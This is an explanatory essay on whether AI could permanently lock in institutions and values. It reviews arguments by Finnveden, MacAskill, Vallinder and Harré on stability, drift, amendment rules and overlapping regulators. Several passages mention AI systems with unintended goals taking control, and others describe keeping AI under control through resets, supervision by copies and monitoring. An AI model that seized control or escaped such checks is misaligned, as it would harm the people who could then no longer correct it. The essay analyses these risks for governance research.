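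The argument also assumes that the alignment problem has been solved, so that designers can reliably give an AI system the goals they intend. Nobody can yet do this for advanced systems. Finnveden and colleagues think the version of the problem that must be solved for lock-in is easier than the general one, because the AI would not have to be smarter than people and a dominant institution without competitors could use slow and wasteful safety methods. If alignment fails, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to take control, rather than human politics to continue as before.

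### Which old causes of change would AI remove?

Past governments ended for many reasons, and Finnveden and colleagues discuss four. AI would affect some of them more directly than others.

| Source of instability | Example | How it might end |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
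| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the direction of the Soviet Union and communist China | AI systems need not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| Technological or social change | Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread | People run out of major inventions, or one group becomes too powerful for any invention to overturn it |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Aligned AI replaces the soldiers and officials on whom the government depends |

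AI most directly affects the risk of rebellion. A ruler today needs thousands of people to carry out orders, and the regime can fall if they refuse. The ruler would no longer need those people if machines reliably carried out the orders instead.

The end of ageing might make institutions only slightly more stable. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power in other ways first. But leaders' deaths have sometimes mattered, as when communist policy changed after Stalin and Mao died.

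AI alone would not prevent foreign intervention. Preventing it would require one power to dominate the world or countries to form a common government. AI would also speed up technological change before that change came to an end. The conditions that would make institutions fragile may therefore come before those that Finnveden and colleagues describe. A period in which rules keep failing could end with one group entrenching its power. People could also lose influence gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, without anyone planning to lock anything in.

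### From possible to fairly likely

The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he argues that events within the lifetimes of people alive today are fairly likely to have lasting effects on the very long-term future.

One of MacAskill's examples is a constitution that an AI system enforces. A dominant government would design an AI to understand and uphold the constitution, then give it authority over the machines that do police and military work. The government would store copies of the original AI in several places, and someone would occasionally restart the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, if each could verify that the other's machines obeyed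 it.

He adds other ways in which values could persist:

- *Very long lives.* Leaders who did not die could hold power indefinitely.
- *Designed successors.* A government could create AI citizens, and perhaps children, who already agreed with it.
- *Self-modification.* A believer might alter their own mind so that no evidence could weaken their faith.
- *Strong defences.* If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, whoever held it first might keep it.

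Leaders could make their power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

This works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough. If the government had a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period, it would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving the first five, which add up to 310 years, but it would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead halved each period, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, its chance of never falling would be about 81 per cent. MacAskill gives reasons why the risk might fall, such as better forecasting and fewer rivals, but no evidence that it would fall this fast.

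MacAskill's case for likelihood also relies on the record of rulers who tried to entrench themselves, including Stalin and Pol Pot. That record is good evidence that people would try, but weaker evidence that they would succeed, since both men's systems later changed or collapsed. MacAskill answers that they lacked the technology, so whether he is right depends on whether AGI arrives soon, whether its makers can align it, and how concentrated power becomes.

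### Why perfect storage may not be enough

Even a perfectly copied rule has to be applied to new situations. Suppose a constitution guarantees every person one vote, and people later learn to make digital copies of themselves. The text does not settle whether a thousand copies of one woman should have a thousand votes. Obeying a rule can also defeat its purpose. Harré describes an Amazon scheduling algorithm that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart, which complied with company policy but led to absences, accidents and protests.

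Finnveden and colleagues would put the question about votes to an AI that preserved the founders' thinking. The AI would first have to learn about the new world, and the way someone explained that world might affect its answer. They suggest briefing many copies in different ways and letting them debate. This would expose answers that depended on the order of the arguments, but not a mistake that all the copies shared.

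Error correction ensures that a computer stores data accurately and runs programs correctly, but a program that runs correctly can still learn something that changes its goals. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AGI's values may be too. Finnveden and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out an AGI's values drifting as it learns.

An institution could guard against drift by often resetting its AI systems to an earlier state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and continually testing them all. But frequent resets would remove useful experience along with unwanted changes. An institution focused only on preventing drift could also avoid unfamiliar ideas, or even stop scientific and philosophical progress. That would keep it stable, but it might be unable to respond to a danger its founders had not foreseen.

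The power to redesign minds could also make society less stable. People might use it to explore new values instead of locking in the old ones, and groups that kept changing might outcompete those that did not. MacAskill assumes that enough powerful people would choose to protect their present values. Some probably would, but the result depends on whether competition continues. Rigidity would be a serious disadvantage in a world of many competing groups, but a rigid group that already controlled the world would have no rivals that could adapt faster.

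### Vallinder's case against early lock-in

Even if people could lock in their institutions, doing so soon might be unwise. Vallinder argues that locking in a feature of society would stop cumulative culture from improving it. The best rule available today may also become a bad one when conditions change.

Past moral beliefs are another reason for caution. Most people now think some values from almost every earlier period were wrong or even horrifying, and future generations will probably think the same about some of ours.

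Vallinder favours variety, so that people can compare different arrangements and copy the better ones. He cites a 2014 experiment in which ten successive generations of five participants learned a difficult task. Groups did much better when newcomers could learn from all five members of the previous generation than when they could learn from only one.

He also cites historians who attribute Europe's industrial growth partly to its political division. Rulers competed for skilled people, and thinkers persecuted in one state could move to another. But scholars across Europe shared Latin and exchanged letters, so good ideas could cross borders. The argument is plausible, but Europe is a single case, and its division also brought centuries of war.

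Vallinder discusses keeping society open through free speech, fairly free migration, and rules to stop any country from becoming powerful enough to impose its goals on the rest. He worries that even a democratic world government might leave too little room for experiment. Governments can think alike even without a common ruler. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, no country allowed trials that deliberately infected volunteers to test the vaccines developed in early 2020.

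Variety in rules is less useful where one group's mistake can harm everyone. Countries that try different rules for AI in schools can learn from each other's results. But for systems that could help someone make a biological weapon, the country with the weakest rules may determine how safe they all are.

Vallinder's proposal itself needs some stability, because somebody has to keep enforcing the rules against domination. He would lock in only features that prevent worse forms of lock-in and help people discover better arrangements. Finnveden and colleagues likewise suggest that an institution might resist every change except those that come through chosen routes, such as voting or moral reflection. Vallinder also accepts that people may one day design better institutions than gradual evolution can, but he warns against assuming too early that they can.

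### Amendment rules and expiry dates

An institution that is hard to change resists good amendments as well as bad ones. Suppose a board has seven members who judge each proposal independently. Each has a 70 per cent chance of supporting a good change and a 30 per cent chance of supporting a bad one.

| Votes needed | Chance that a good change passes | Chance that a bad change passes |
|---|---|---|
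| 4 of 7 | 87% | 13% |
| 5 of 7 | 65% | 3% |
| 6 of 7 | 33% | 0.4% |

A high threshold for changes suits a rule that a single bad change could ruin, such as one protecting the board's independence. It suits technical details less well, because mistakes in them are easier to fix and they need updating more often.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, makes some changes easier than others. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the result binds everyone. To add a new chemical, they need a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let experts update tests and thresholds quickly while making it much harder to remove the duty to test.

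Expiry dates address a different problem, that an outdated rule may stay in place because nobody gets round to repealing it. If a rule expires after five years, lawmakers have to decide whether they still want it. But opponents can then end the rule just by blocking its renewal. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended this way in 2004, when Congress let it lapse after ten years. For a safety rule, it may be better to require a review by a fixed date but keep the rule in force until lawmakers replace it. Expiry dates suit emergency powers and exemptions better, because the danger with those is that they last too long.

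### Several authorities at once

Institutions can also guard against failure by dividing responsibility. Harré recommends several authorities with partly overlapping powers. They could try different rules, and a company that won over one of them would still have to satisfy the others. He bases much of his proposal on the principles that Elinor Ostrom found in communities that managed shared resources well.

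| Ostrom's principle | Harré's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | State which decisions people make and which AI makes |
| Fit with local conditions | Adapt systems to local knowledge and practice |
| Collective choice | Let the people affected help to design and govern a system |
| Monitoring | Watch its behaviour and effects openly |
| Graduated sanctions | Start with mild corrections and go as far as switching it off |
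| Conflict resolution | Settle disputes quickly and let people override the system |
| Right to self-government | Have outside authorities respect local arrangements |
| Nested layers | Coordinate rules from single workplaces up to whole industries |

He adds three principles of his own, which call for systems that people can understand, checks on whether AI serves the whole institution's aims, and controlled experiments.

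Harré illustrates graduated sanctions with a game in which each of two players can cooperate or cheat. Each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would lose less if they both cooperated than if they both cheated. If cheating also brings a penalty of 0.4 for each past offence, a player with three past offences faces a penalty of 1.2 for cheating again. That is more than the 1 they would gain, so cooperating becomes the better choice.

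Mild penalties for first offences are sensible when the breach is minor, since people make mistakes and penalties can be unfair. They would be dangerous if a first offence could cause a catastrophe. A regulator could use mild penalties for late reports, but it would need the power to stop a dangerous training run before it began.

The nested layers partly address the problem of speed. Harré points out that financial markets combine automatic limits that work within milliseconds with daily risk reviews and slower changes to company rules. AI regulators could similarly use automatic controls on what a system may do and have people revise those controls more slowly. This would work only while people could still tell whether the controls were serving their purpose.

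Harré's best example of durability is ICANN, the organisation that has coordinated internet domain names since 1998. Governments, companies, engineers and civil groups all take part in its decisions. When the United States government gave up its oversight role in 2016, the members strengthened ICANN's accountability and kept its main principles. But almost everyone benefits from one agreed system of internet names, whereas an AI company may gain by breaking a safety rule that its rivals follow, so ICANN's success may not carry over to AI. Harré also chose his cases to illustrate his principles, so they do not show how often such designs fail.

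Overlapping authorities help most when they gather their own evidence. If state, national and international regulators all rely on tests that a company ran, they may all miss the same fault. Overlap also makes regulators more likely to block safe products by mistake, and companies have reason to prefer a single set of rules. According to thezvi, a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden much state law on AI. One national rule can be clearer and stronger than many local ones, but if it fails, the states have less power to correct the problem.

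AI could one day help enforce the arrangements for correcting institutions. An AI system might, for example, uphold an amendment rule and refuse orders from any leader who tried to cancel a vote. This would use the methods of Finnveden and colleagues to keep change possible instead of preventing it. But votes would do little to correct a government that could design its voters, as in MacAskill's example of citizens created to agree with it. A constitution meant to stay correctable would therefore have to protect people's ability to form their own views as well as their right to vote.
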